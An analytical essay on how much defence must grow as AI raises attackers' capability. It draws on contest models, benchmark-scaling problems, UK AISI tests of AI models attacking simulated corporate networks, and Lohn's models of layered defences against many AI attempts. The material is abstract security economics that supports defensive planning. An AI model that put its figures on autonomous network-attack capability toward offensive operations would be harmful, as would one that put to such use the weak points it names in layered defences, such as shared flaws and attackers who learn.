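# How Defence Needs Grow with AI Attack Capability

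## Measuring how defence needs grow with attack capability

Banks, software firms, police forces and armies all spend money to prevent theft and damage, and the chance that an attack succeeds depends on what both sides have put in. When attackers grow stronger, defenders must usually do more to stay as safe as they were. Military scholars have long studied a related subject, the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what the defender has spent. They have paid much less attention to how that balance changes when both sides grow, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) pointed out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* The question matters more now that artificial intelligence (AI) does work for attackers and defenders that used to need skilled people.

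Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on protecting its network, and at this level it can expect one serious break-in every ten years. If the effort criminals put into attacking it then rises a hundredfold, the company might have to spend $3 million or $1 billion a year to keep the same expected rate of break-ins, depending on how the attacks and defences work. Its spending would not necessarily have to rise in proportion to the criminals' effort, to $100 million.

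A hundredfold rise is plausible. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, criminals with a fixed AI budget can buy a hundred times as much work of the same quality after about 22 months. Other measures show a much slower fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted posted prices across the whole market for model quality and found that they roughly halved each year. At that rate, the same hundredfold gain takes more than six years. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models process far more text to reach an answer. So an attacker who accepts last year's quality probably gets most of the discount that Roodman and Bye describe, while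 one who always buys the newest model gets higher-quality work but not more of it.

### Required defence and its elasticity

Required defence is the least defensive effort that keeps expected harm, or the chance of a successful attack, at a fixed level. Its elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which required defence rises when attack capability rises by 1 per cent. If ε is constant, required defence grows as attack capability raised to the power ε, so a hundredfold rise in attack capability multiplies required defence by 100^ε. Growth is sublinear when ε is below 1, proportional when ε equals 1 and superlinear when ε is above 1. Logarithmic growth is slower than any of these, with each tenfold rise in attack capability adding the same amount to required defence. For the company that starts at $1 million, the costs are as follows.

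| Attack effort rises | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 | Logarithmic ($1m more per tenfold rise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | $3.2m | $10m | $32m | $2m |
| 100-fold | $10m | $100m | $1bn | $3m |
| 1,000-fold | $32m | $1bn | $32bn | $4m |

Small errors in ε matter a good deal over large increases in attack capability. If attack capability grows a hundredfold, defence must grow 63-fold when ε is 0.9 and 158-fold when ε is 1.1.

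Garfinkel and Dafoe write the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D, a general form of what economists call a contest success function. All the pairs of A and D that produce the same level of success form a constant-risk curve. If both axes are logarithmic and defence is on the vertical axis, the slope of this curve is ε. If the curve is a straight line, a single value of ε describes the whole relationship, but often it will bend. In the logarithmic column of the table, ε falls from about 0.43 to about 0.14 as the attack grows a hundredfold. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the physical example of a country walling off its border. Invaders can concentrate on any gap, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice a wall along half of it. An estimate of ε should therefore be given with the range over which it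 applies, and one taken from small attacks may be a poor guide to large ones.

The measurement also needs a stated outcome. The essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* describes a hypothetical invader who must outspend the defender three to one to seize half of a country, but only match the defender's spending to seize all of it, because a small population cannot hold the whole territory. Similarly, a company may find it cheap to keep criminals from stealing everything but very expensive to keep them from stealing anything.

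Required defence differs from optimal spending, which is the budget that minimises the sum of spending and expected loss. A firm that spends optimally may still let its risk rise. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms adopting AI and finds that the optimal budget cannot fully offset an attack surface (all the places where an attacker might get in) that grows faster than the firm's use of AI.

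### Level and slope

Most discussion of whether attack or defence "has the advantage" compares the resources each side needs today. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, mentions the military rule of thumb that an invading force must be three times the size of the defending force, and the common belief that attackers have the advantage in computer security. Neither claim establishes how defence needs change as attacks grow.

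Two hypothetical defenders each face $1 of attack effort. To hold risk steady, the first must spend $10 and has an ε of 0.5, while the second must spend only $0.10 and has an ε of 1.5. When attack effort reaches $100, both must spend $100. When it reaches $10,000, the first must spend $1,000 and the second $100,000. Anyone comparing their initial spending alone would have thought the first defender was in a much worse position.

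Some standard definitions hide this by assuming proportionality. Garfinkel and Dafoe quote the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, who defined the balance as the ratio of offensive to defensive investment that an attacker needs to win. If $3 million of offence is just enough to beat $1 million of defence, the balance is 3:1. They observe that a single ratio implies that $6 million just beats $2 million, and so on, which amounts to setting ε at 1 without evidence. In their own measure, the ratio can vary with the defender's budget. As budgets grow, it shifts in the defender's favour if ε is below 1 and in the attacker's favour if ε is above 1.

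Marginal comparisons cause a subtler confusion. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an economic model of AI in cybersecurity, defines R as the ratio of the attacker's marginal effectiveness to the defender's. Along a constant-risk curve, R is the number of extra dollars of defence that cancel one extra dollar of attack, so ε equals R multiplied by A/D. The required defence of the first of the two defenders above grows only with the square root of the attack, even though its starting R of 5 looks dire.

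The slope can also be easier to measure than the level. According to Lohn, published estimates of the cost of offensive cyber operations differ by six orders of magnitude, so nobody can state the level with confidence. But if an estimate is wrong by the same factor throughout, that factor cancels out of ε. An error that changes over time would distort the measurement, for instance if analysts could estimate the cost of attacks well for 2020 but badly for 2026.

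### Attempts, resources and skill

Attack capability can grow through more attempts, more resources (money or computation) per attempt, or more skill, meaning better methods with the same resources. These put different demands on a defender. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, so the defender expects one break-in a year. If they make a million attempts of the same kind, the defender must cut the chance of success per attempt to one in a million to keep the expected number of break-ins at one a year. If they still make 10,000 attempts but spend a hundred times as much on each, the defender faces the same number of better-prepared attacks, and the cost of keeping break-ins at that rate may be quite different.

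Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show that an attacker cannot always replace one large attempt with many small ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports results on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No AI model completed it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, which testers use to measure computation. Thirty separate attempts of a million tokens each would use the same total but, on this evidence, would all fail.

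Growth in skill is the increase in capability at a fixed budget. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI gave every model 2.5 million tokens per task and estimated the length of task, in human expert time, that it could complete with 80 per cent reliability. As of February 2026, this length, called the model's time horizon, had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two models released soon afterwards exceeded that trend. The measured growth rate depends on the token budget. For models from the latest year of testing, AISI found a trend about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large budget.

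### The problem of units

Attempts and dollars have natural units, so doubling them has a clear meaning, but skill has no such unit. A model that scores 80 on a benchmark where an older one scored 40 has answered twice as many questions, but it may not be twice as good at breaking into computers. Without a way to measure the ratio between two models' capabilities, the claim that defence must grow "in proportion" to attack capability is meaningless.

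More sophisticated scores have this problem too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each of 179 models. In its statistical model, an AI system's score on a benchmark depends on the system's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a slope specific to that benchmark. Adding a constant to all the capabilities and difficulties leaves the predictions unchanged, as does dividing them all by some number and multiplying the slopes by it. The zero and the unit therefore have to be chosen, and the paper fixes them with a reference benchmark. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes a running index built on this method, instead set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and it warns that absolute values on the index are meaningless.

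The effect on ε is large. Suppose a defender needed exactly twice as much defence against criminals using GPT-5 as against the same criminals using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Epoch AI launched the index, it gave a rough rule that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon on software tasks, which provides a third scale for the comparison.

| Scale | GPT-5 relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ε if required defence doubled |
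|---|---|---|
| Original score of Ho and colleagues | about 1.4 times | about 2 |
| Epoch AI's index | 1.15 times | about 5 |
| Time horizon | about 16 times | 0.25 |

One and the same fact about defence comes out as steeply superlinear or as comfortably sublinear.

Chess-style ratings also have an arbitrary zero. They can be converted into odds of winning, whose ratios are meaningful, but *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a model that beats a rival on coding problems at odds of a thousand to one is not necessarily a thousand times better at coding. Time horizons are more contentious. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* counts them among the few natural measures, since hours are real quantities. The first essay objects that if capability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes)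 would exceed all previous progress in AI. This is a good reason not to equate time horizon with capability, but a weaker reason not to use it here, because an elasticity with respect to human hours is valid as long as it isn't presented as an elasticity with respect to general capability.

A better remedy is to convert skill into effort by measuring how much more effort an older attacker needs to succeed as often as a newer one against the same defence. If it needs six times as much, the gain in skill is equivalent to a sixfold gain in effort, and ε is meaningful again.

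AISI's cyber tests allow a rough estimate of how much more computation a weaker model needs to match the frontier. One recent model could manage tasks of about 40 minutes on 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours on 50 million. The trend for the best models stood at about 2 hours on the smaller budget and 14 hours on the larger. A straight line through the first model's two results, on logarithmic axes, suggests it would need about 16 million tokens to reach 2 hours, a little over six times the frontier's budget. To reach 14 hours it would need some 400 million tokens, eight times the frontier's budget, if the line continued that far beyond the tested range. The multiplier rises with the difficulty of the task, so a single figure for how much better attackers have become will be misleading for some tasks.

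Sometimes no exchange rate exists. No model had completed Cooling Tower, another of AISI's simulated networks, until a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts, and nobody knows what budget, if any, would have let an earlier model complete it. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test suite, which puts the exchange rate below one for those tasks. The simulated networks also had no defenders. Against a defender who watches and responds, extra computation might be a much poorer substitute for skill, since long, clumsy attacks give the defender more chances to detect them.

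### Why the exponent matters for forecasts of AI

Forecasts about AI and security often depend on whether defenders can keep up by spending a fixed share of their money or computing power on defence. Whether they can depends on the elasticity, ε. Suppose AI progress makes each dollar a hundred times more effective for both attackers and defenders, and neither side changes its budget. Required defence rises by a factor of 100^ε, while each dollar buys a hundred times as much defence, so the cost of the required defence changes by a factor of 100^(ε−1). If ε is 0.5, the cost falls to a tenth. If ε is 1, the cost stays the same and a fixed share is exactly enough. If ε is 1.5, the cost rises tenfold, and it rises tenfold again after the next hundredfold advance.

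Assuming that AI helps both sides equally is generous to defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that results about growing investment on both sides matter only if companies actually invest. Lohn lists the defender's heavier bureaucracy and need for reliable systems among the attacker's advantages, and cheaper computation removes neither. If AI makes attackers' money a hundred times more effective and defenders' money only ten times, a defender with an ε of 0.5 can keep risk constant on an unchanged budget. A defender with an ε of 1 needs ten times the budget, and one with an ε of 1.5 needs a hundred times.

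## What contest models say about scaling

Economists have long used formulas called contest success functions to model the outcome of a struggle. The formulas became popular in the study of lobbying, and economists have since applied them to wars, lawsuits, advertising and sport. Each one implies a value of ε. Fixing the attacker's chance of success and solving for the defender's effort gives the required defence.

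### The ratio form

The most widely used formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. In a general version, with attack effort A and defence effort D, the attacker succeeds with probability

p = A^m / (A^m + D^n)

Doubling attack effort multiplies the attacker's odds of success by 2^m, and doubling defence effort divides them by 2^n. Solving for D gives the constant-risk curve:

D = [(1 − p)/p]^(1/n) × A^(m/n)

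The part in brackets stays constant as long as p does, so required defence grows as A^(m/n), and ε is simply m/n.

Tullock used the same power for both sides, which makes ε equal to 1 whatever the power is. To hold the attacker's chance at 10 per cent, a defender needs nine times the attacker's effort if both powers are 1, and three times if both are 2. With a higher power, the side with more effort wins more reliably, but defence must still grow in proportion to attack.

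If m is 1 and n is 2, returns to effort rise more steeply for the defender, and the required defence is three times the square root of A. The defender needs 30 units against 100 units of attack and 300 units against 10,000, so a hundredfold rise in attack requires a tenfold rise in defence, and ε is 0.5. If the powers are swapped, ε is 2, and the same hundredfold rise in attack requires 10,000 times as much defence.

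Economists often give one side an advantage more simply, by multiplying its effort term by a constant. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013), a survey of these formulas, mentions lawsuits, where the side arguing for the truth may have a natural advantage. A defender with such an advantage needs less effort at every scale, but ε is still 1 if the powers are equal.

### The difference form

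Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a formula in which the outcome depends on the gap between the two efforts:

p = 1 / (1 + exp[k(D − A)])

Here k sets how strongly a given gap in effort affects the outcome. To hold the attacker's chance of success at p, the defender needs D = A + ln[(1 − p)/p]/k, which is the attacker's effort plus a fixed margin. If k is 0.04, a value Hirshleifer uses in examples, the margin for a 10 per cent chance is about 55 units.

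| Attack effort | Ratio form, equal powers of 1 | Ratio form, m = 1 and n = 2 | Difference form, k = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 9.5 | 65 |
| 100 | 900 | 30 | 155 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 95 | 1,055 |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 300 | 10,055 |

In the difference form ε equals A/D. It is only 0.15 when attack effort is 10, because most of the defence consists of the margin, but it reaches 0.65 at 100 and 0.95 at 1,000. Once the attack is large compared with the margin, defence has to grow almost exactly in proportion. (For a defender willing to lose more than half the time, the margin is negative and ε approaches 1 from above.)

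Hirshleifer had other reasons for preferring the difference form. Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to any opponent who commits anything. Peace can never last, because when neither side is armed, a side that makes the smallest effort raises its chance of winning from 50 to 100 per cent. He thought the ratio form suited uniform battlefields with full information, and the difference form suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors.

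The difference form implies that a defender can lose to an attacker who makes no effort. With k at 0.04, a defender who puts in 40 units of effort still loses to such an attacker 17 per cent of the time. That may be realistic for a country that could collapse without being attacked, but money isn't stolen from a bank account unless someone tries to steal it. The formula is therefore least believable for small attacks, which is also where its ε differs most from 1.

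### Garfinkel and Dafoe's two models

Garfinkel and Dafoe instead built their formulas from descriptions of particular kinds of attack. Besides the ratio of investments an attacker needs to win, they track the attacker's expected success when the two sides' investments keep a fixed ratio, such as one to one. As both investments grow, this expected success rises if ε is above 1 and falls if ε is below 1.

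In their ground-invasion model, an attacker tries to push troops through a border that it can strike at N points. Each side can usefully place only a limited number of troops at one point, because crowded troops obstruct each other and are easy targets for artillery. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly across the points. The attacker sends as many troops as will fit to as many points as it can. At each point it loses B soldiers for every defender there, and the rest get through.

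In Garfinkel and Dafoe's main example, the border has ten points and B is 2. Suppose also that a point holds at most 10,000 troops. If each side has 10,000, the defender can post only 1,000 at each point, and the attacker sends everyone to one point, loses 2,000 and gets 8,000 through. If each side has 20,000, the attacker strikes two points and gets 12,000 through. With 40,000 on each side, the number falls to 8,000, because the attacker now meets 4,000 defenders at each of four points. With 50,000 on each side, nobody gets through. Growth in both armies helps the attacker first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

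Their second model concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random and independently of the other, and the defender's finds become useless to the attacker. The expected number of zero days is

S = A × (N − D)/N

as long as neither side has found everything. In a program with 120 flaws, two sides that find 12 each leave the attacker with about 11 zero days. If they find 60 each, the attacker has 30. If they find 108 each, the attacker is back to about 11, and if they find all 120, it has none.

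While both sides have found few of the flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both gives the attacker more new zero days than it removes. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker mostly finds ones the defender already knows. The border works the same way, with gaps between defenders in place of undiscovered flaws.

Required defence follows by fixing S. Suppose the country can tolerate 10,000 troops getting through, and the software maker can tolerate ten zero days.

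| Attack doubles | Required defence rises | Average ε |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 to 30,000 troops | 12,500 to 33,300 troops | 1.4 |
| 50,000 to 100,000 troops | 40,000 to 45,000 troops | 0.2 |
| 12 to 24 flaws found | 20 to 70 flaws found | 1.8 |
| 60 to 120 flaws found | 100 to 110 flaws found | 0.1 |

In the software model, ε equals the number of flaws the defender has not found divided by the number it has found. It is therefore above 1 until the defender has found half of all the flaws, and below 1 afterwards. Once the attacker has found all 120 flaws, required defence stops rising at 110, however much more effort the attacker makes.

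Earlier work on each kind of attack fits part of this pattern. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued that larger armies on both sides help the defender, who needs a certain density of troops to hold a front. In a much more detailed model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, growth also helps the attacker first and the defender later. In computer security, Eric Rescorla argued that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so defenders gain little by searching for them, and growth on both sides strongly favours attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that this fairly describes low investment, but not what would happen if defenders could find most of their flaws.

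If automated tools multiply the number of flaws each side finds, in this model they help attackers until the defender is past the halfway point. If using similar tools also leads both sides to the same flaws, that overlap helps defenders from the start, so the short-term effect of automation is unclear.

### What the result depends on

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee the pattern. First, a defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there. Second, with enough investment, the defender can cover every point. Third, at some lower level of investment, the attacker can exploit a gap. Fourth, the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point and achieves something if it succeeds at any point. They tested several changes to their assumptions, including reinforcements for the armies and diminishing returns to the search for flaws, and concluded that the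 mechanism still holds under reasonable variations.

The ability to cover every point is the condition most likely to fail, and their missile example shows what happens when it does. A ship fires D interceptors at A incoming missiles and shares them out evenly. Each interceptor stops its missile with probability P, and a missile that gets past hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

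S = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If the attacker and the defender both double their missiles, the expected number of hits also doubles, whatever the scale. If each interceptor works half the time, every missile that isn't intercepted hits, and the ship can accept one expected hit, then it needs 8 interceptors against 4 missiles, 64 against 16 and 384 against 64. A 16-fold increase in attacking missiles therefore requires 48 times as many interceptors, an average ε of about 1.4. As the attack grows, ε falls towards 1, reaching 1.14 at about 1,000 missiles. So even if growth always favours offence, it need not make defence infeasible.

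With enough interceptors, the ship could in principle surround itself with a wall of them, and ε would drop below 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this could work, because interceptors packed so closely would interfere with and destroy one another. They think a wall of defensive drones is more plausible, though far from certain, because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

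Saturation also requires a fixed number of points to cover. The software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, but real programs keep changing. If new flaws arrive faster than the defender can find them, the defender may never pass the halfway point. The models also have only one round, so they cannot represent a defender who learns from one attack before the next.

The choice of outcome matters just as much. If the software maker wanted no more than a tenth of the attacker's finds to be usable, it would have to find 108 of the 120 flaws regardless of how many the attacker found, and ε would always be zero. At low investment, ε is very high partly because required defence starts at zero, and any growth from near zero is large in percentage terms. Required defence starts at zero because an attacker who finds ten flaws or fewer cannot exceed a limit of ten zero days.

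### Assumptions built into the formulas

The standard formulas assume even more of the answer. The ratio form can be derived from a few general conditions, and the one that sets it apart from its rivals is that multiplying both efforts by the same number leaves the chances of winning unchanged, which means that ε equals 1. For the difference form, the condition is that adding the same amount to both efforts leaves the chances unchanged, which means that the defender needs a fixed margin. *New contest success functions* (2014) characterises a family of formulas that satisfy a mixture of the two conditions, so a theorist can also assume something in between.

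Jia and colleagues suggest that the ratio form is probably popular because it is easy to work with, while in several standard models the difference form gives the players no stable pair of efforts unless they randomise. These are good reasons for a theorist to prefer the ratio form, but they are not evidence that a bank facing a hundred times as much fraud needs a hundred times as much protection.

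The ratio form is the difference form applied to the logarithm of effort, so the two are the same formula in different units. The difference form will fit well if we measure attackers by a chess-style rating, where equal gaps give equal odds, and the ratio form will fit well if we measure the same attackers by a quantity that grows exponentially with that rating. We can therefore infer little about required spending from a good fit until we know how spending relates to the measure.

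### Estimates from real contests

Few researchers have tried to estimate these formulas from data. In *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, Hwang (2009) fitted them to 315 battles from seventeenth-century Europe, measuring effort by the number of soldiers on each side. The ratio form fitted much better than the difference form. With both forms at their best-fitting values, the results of the battles were about 300,000 times as probable under the ratio form. This makes sense for armies of very different sizes, since 5,000 extra soldiers matter more to an army of 10,000 than to one of 100,000. But the ratio form predicted the winner in only 68 per cent of battles, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

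For seventeenth-century armies, the estimated exponent was 0.70, so an army with twice as many soldiers as an otherwise similar opponent would win about 62 per cent of the time. Hwang estimated an exponent of 3.4 from 188 observations from the Second World War, which gives a side with twice the strength a 91 per cent chance of winning. To hold an opponent's chance to 10 per cent, a seventeenth-century army would have needed about 23 times the enemy's numbers, and a Second World War army about 1.9 times the enemy's combat power. This comparison is rough because the measures of strength differ. The formula sets ε to 1 in both cases, and the Second World War data could not have shown a different value because they recorded only the ratio between the two sides' strengths.

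Hwang also fitted a more flexible formula to the seventeenth-century battles. It has an extra parameter, ρ, which is 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form, and it implies that ε equals (D/A)^(ρ−1). Hwang estimated ρ at 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22. For a defender with twice the attacker's effort, the 95 per cent confidence interval for ρ gives values of ε from about 0.8 to 1.5. If ε stayed constant, a hundredfold rise in attack would require about 40 times as much defence at ε = 0.8 and 1,000 times as much at ε = 1.5. A later article by Hwang (2012), *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war*, develops the idea behind this formula.

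Even a precise estimate would not have shown whether defence must grow in proportion to attack. The data recorded which army won but not which one attacked, and Hwang chose at random which army's result to count. Both armies got the same formula with the same exponents, so the estimate could not detect a difference between m and n. In the ratio form, any departure from proportionality comes from that difference.

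Effort is hard to measure in almost every setting. Jia and colleagues note that researchers have used troop numbers, casualties and money as stand-ins, but that battles also depend on morale, intelligence and logistics, which are hard to add up. Effort also responds to how a contest is going. In a study of professional basketball, Jia excluded games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, since coaches then rest their best players. Jia also excluded regular-season games after 31 March, when some teams had little left to play for. Similarly, a company may well raise its security budget after a break-in, so a naive analysis of cybersecurity data could conclude that spending on defence attracts attackers.

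Jia and colleagues also report that researchers have found the leading formulas practically indistinguishable in data. The comparisons they cite are mostly between the difference form and the probit form, a close relative that assumes a different distribution of luck. Psychologists who compared the two in the 1960s disagreed about which was better, and a later review judged that telling them apart would take an unrealistic amount of data. The choice between these two hardly affects how much defence is needed, because in both the chance of winning depends only on the gap between the efforts, so the defender needs a fixed margin. The choice between the ratio and difference forms matters more, and data from the seventeenth-century battles did distinguish between them.

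### The case for the models

Defenders of contest models can reply that the formulas follow from plausible accounts of how contests work. Jia and colleagues sort these accounts into four kinds and show that each can produce the ratio form. In one kind, a side's performance depends partly on luck. If effort is multiplied by a random factor with a suitable distribution, the result is the ratio form, and if luck is added to effort, the result is the difference form. Another kind starts from general conditions such as those above. A third supposes that somebody designs the contest, for example a government that wants lobbyists to spend as much as possible. This kind has little bearing on security, since nobody designs the contest between a burglar and a householder.

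The remaining kind derives the formula from a specific process. In one example, firms compete for a patent by running trials. Each trial produces an idea of random quality, and the best idea wins. If an attacker ran A trials and a defender ran D, each of the A + D trials would be equally likely to produce the best idea, so the attacker would win with probability A/(A + D). This is the ratio form with both powers equal to 1. *Clausewitz on Auctions* (Häfner, 2012) derives a Tullock formula for warfare by modelling a war as a tug-of-war made up of many battles.

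These derivations improve on picking a formula for its algebra, because they replace an abstract choice with claims that can be checked. But they give different values of ε, even though the patent race and the search for software flaws both have two sides making independent random tries. In the race, ε is always 1, because a better idea is always possible and only the best one counts. In the search, ε starts well above 1 and falls towards zero, because the flaws run out and every one the defender misses counts. Choosing between them for a real system requires knowing whether its flaws are running out, and how an attacker's odds respond when each side's effort changes separately. Experiments with AI attackers and defenders can measure that response.

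## Layered defences against many attempts

Most organisations rely on making an attacker pass several obstacles in a row, which neither the patent race nor the search for software flaws requires. A thief who wants a company's files may have to get past a firewall, steal a password, evade the antivirus software and avoid the staff who watch for unusual activity. Security engineers call this defence in depth, and it gives the clearest case for strongly sublinear growth in required defence.

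Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works out what would happen if AI attackers made huge numbers of attempts and every attempt were different. Today's worms and botnets already make huge numbers of attempts, but they repeat the same technique, so their attempts against any one target usually all fail or all succeed.

### The blockade model

In what Lohn calls a blockade, the defender tries to stop every attempt at one layer or another. Suppose there are n layers, each of which fails to stop a given attempt with probability p, independently of the others. An attempt passes all of them with probability pⁿ. If attackers make N independent attempts, the chance of at least one breach is

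L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

When a breach is unlikely, this is almost exactly N × pⁿ. Fixing L at the level the defender will tolerate gives

N ≈ L/pⁿ, or n ≈ ln(N/L) / ln(1/p)

Each added layer multiplies the number of attempts a defence can withstand, so the number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. In Lohn's example, the defender tolerates a 0.1 per cent chance of a breach and each layer fails 43 per cent of the time. Ten layers are enough against 5 attempts, and 27 against 5 million.

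| Attempts | Layers needed if each fails 43% of the time | Layers needed if each fails 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 81 |
| 5,000 | 19 | 147 |
| 5 million | 27 | 212 |
| 5 billion | 35 | 278 |

If we measure defence by the number of layers, the elasticity of required defence with respect to attempts is ε = 1/ln(N/L). It falls from 0.12 at 5 attempts to 0.045 at 5 million. Weaker layers increase the number required but don't change ε.

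Giving every layer the same p is a cautious assumption. Two layers that each fail half the time let a quarter of attempts through, whereas a perfect layer combined with a useless one has the same average failure rate but lets nothing through.

A defender could also improve the existing layers. For ten layers to withstand 5 million attempts, each would have to fail about 11 per cent of the time instead of 43 per cent. The cost depends on how good a layer can get. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019), an earlier paper that introduced these models, suggests that a layer's price is proportional to 1/(p − p_best), where p is its failure rate and p_best is the lowest rate anyone can achieve. If p_best is zero, the price of each layer rises fourfold. If it is 10 per cent, the price rises about 45-fold, and if it is 11 per cent, ten layers cannot withstand that many attempts at any price. Adding 17 ordinary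 layers instead would multiply the cost by only 2.7, provided the defender can find 17 that fail independently.

### Delay, and attackers who learn

Layers can also work by slowing an attacker down. In Lohn's delay model, every layer eventually gives way, but breaking it takes time τ, during which the defender detects intruders at a rate λ. An attacker gets through one layer undetected with probability e^(−λτ) and through n layers with probability e^(−λτn). This is the blockade formula with e^(−λτ) in place of p, so the number of layers needed again grows with the logarithm of the number of attackers. If detection takes as long on average as breaking a layer (λτ = 1), the defender needs about 21 layers to hold the risk at 0.1 per cent against a million attackers and about 35 against a trillion.

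If AI makes attackers and defenders both a thousand times faster, λτ stays the same, but attackers can make a thousand times as many attempts in a year, so defenders need about seven more layers. If only attackers speed up, even by a factor of ten, λτ falls to 0.1 and defending against a million attackers takes 207 layers instead of 21, before counting the extra attempts. Lohn doubts the speed gap will grow that large, because phishing has to wait for a human victim, stolen files move no faster than the network allows, and defenders can slow attacks by requiring human approval for risky actions.

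Attackers who learn are a greater threat. Lohn first considers an attacker who fails at each layer once and then knows how to beat it. That attacker needs only 2n attempts to pass n layers, so doubling the layers only doubles the attempts they withstand, and ε is 1. More generally, if a layer stays broken once the attacker has beaten it, n layers withstand about n/p attempts on average. At p = 0.43, ten layers withstand about 23 attempts. If the attacker had to pass all ten in the same attempt, they would withstand about 4,600.

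If the defender can detect failed attempts, the number of layers needed again grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of attackers. Suppose each failed attempt exposes the attacker with probability d, and the defender then removes the attacker and repairs every layer. Lohn's rough condition for a workable defence is that nd/p must exceed the logarithm of the number of attackers by a few units. For 100,000 attackers, with d and p both at 5 per cent, Lohn concludes that 15 layers keep the chance of a breach below 5 per cent.

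That figure is far too optimistic, because the calculation uses the average number of attempts an attacker needs, and lucky attackers need far fewer. With d and p equal, an attacker has about a 51 per cent chance of breaking each layer before detection. The chance of passing all 15 is about one in 22,000, so four or five of the 100,000 attackers should succeed, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99 per cent. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes 22 layers. The number of layers needed still grows logarithmically, by about three and a half for each tenfold rise in attackers. Lohn (2026), a version for a workshop on the economics of information security, repeats the example with the same equations and does not model correlated layers.

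The result also requires each attacker to break the layers afresh. Lohn assumes that attackers won't share what they learn, for fear that defenders are listening. The earlier paper includes a model in which a layer that one attacker breaks stays broken until the defender finds and repairs it. If repairs take ten times as long as breaking a layer, a single attacker keeps about ten layers broken, and a hundred attackers keep about a thousand broken. The defender needs more layers than that, so the required defence grows in proportion to the number of attackers. Lohn calls this "playing whack-a-mole" and considers it untenable against many attackers unless the defender can impose long delays and make quick repairs. The 2025 model also leaves out an effect that helps defenders. Changing a stolen password or fixing a flaw after one attack stops every other attacker who was relying on it.

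### When skill grows instead of attempts

The number of layers needed grows logarithmically with the number of attempts, but AI may also make attackers more skilful, which raises p, the failure rate of each layer. The last column of the table above shows the effect. If better methods raise p from 43 to 90 per cent, the defender needs about 80 layers instead of 10 against the same 5 attempts. At 99 per cent the number is about 850, and at 99.9 per cent about 8,500. Each time the chance that a layer holds falls tenfold, the defender needs roughly ten times as many layers, so required defence grows in proportion to skill measured this way.

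Adding layers protects better against more attempts than against more skilled attackers. Against ten layers, raising an attacker's chance of beating each layer from 43 to 90 per cent has the same effect as making 1,600 times as many attempts. Against 27 layers, the same gain in skill has the same effect as making more than 400 million times as many attempts. A defender who adds layers to stop a flood of unskilled attacks therefore ends up relying heavily on attackers remaining unskilled.

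### Shared flaws and hard attacks

All of these results assume that layers fail independently. Lohn's 2019 paper relaxes this assumption by multiplying the chance of failure by a factor f for every layer after the first. If f is 1.5, the defender in the blockade example needs about 19 layers instead of 10 against 5 attempts, and about 50 instead of 27 against 5 million. The number of layers still grows logarithmically with the number of attempts, because each new layer stops a constant share of the attacks that reach it.

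Real layers may not do even that. In the Swiss cheese model of accidents, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies to AI safety, each protection is a slice with holes in it, and harm happens only when the holes line up. A flaw common to every layer, such as an administrator's account that can switch them all off or a bug in an operating system they all run on, is a hole in the same place in every slice. The paper argues more generally that all safety techniques depend on fallible bottlenecks, such as the people who write the code.

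Suppose one attempt in a million exploits such a flaw. The chance that an attempt succeeds then cannot fall below one in a million, however many layers there are. A defender who tolerates a 0.1 per cent chance of a breach therefore cannot withstand 1,000 attempts with any number of layers. If each layer otherwise fails 43 per cent of the time, 500 attempts require 17 layers, only one more than without the flaw, and 990 attempts require 22. As the number of attempts approaches 1,000, ε grows without bound, but a defender who had measured it at 50 or 100 attempts would have found it low.

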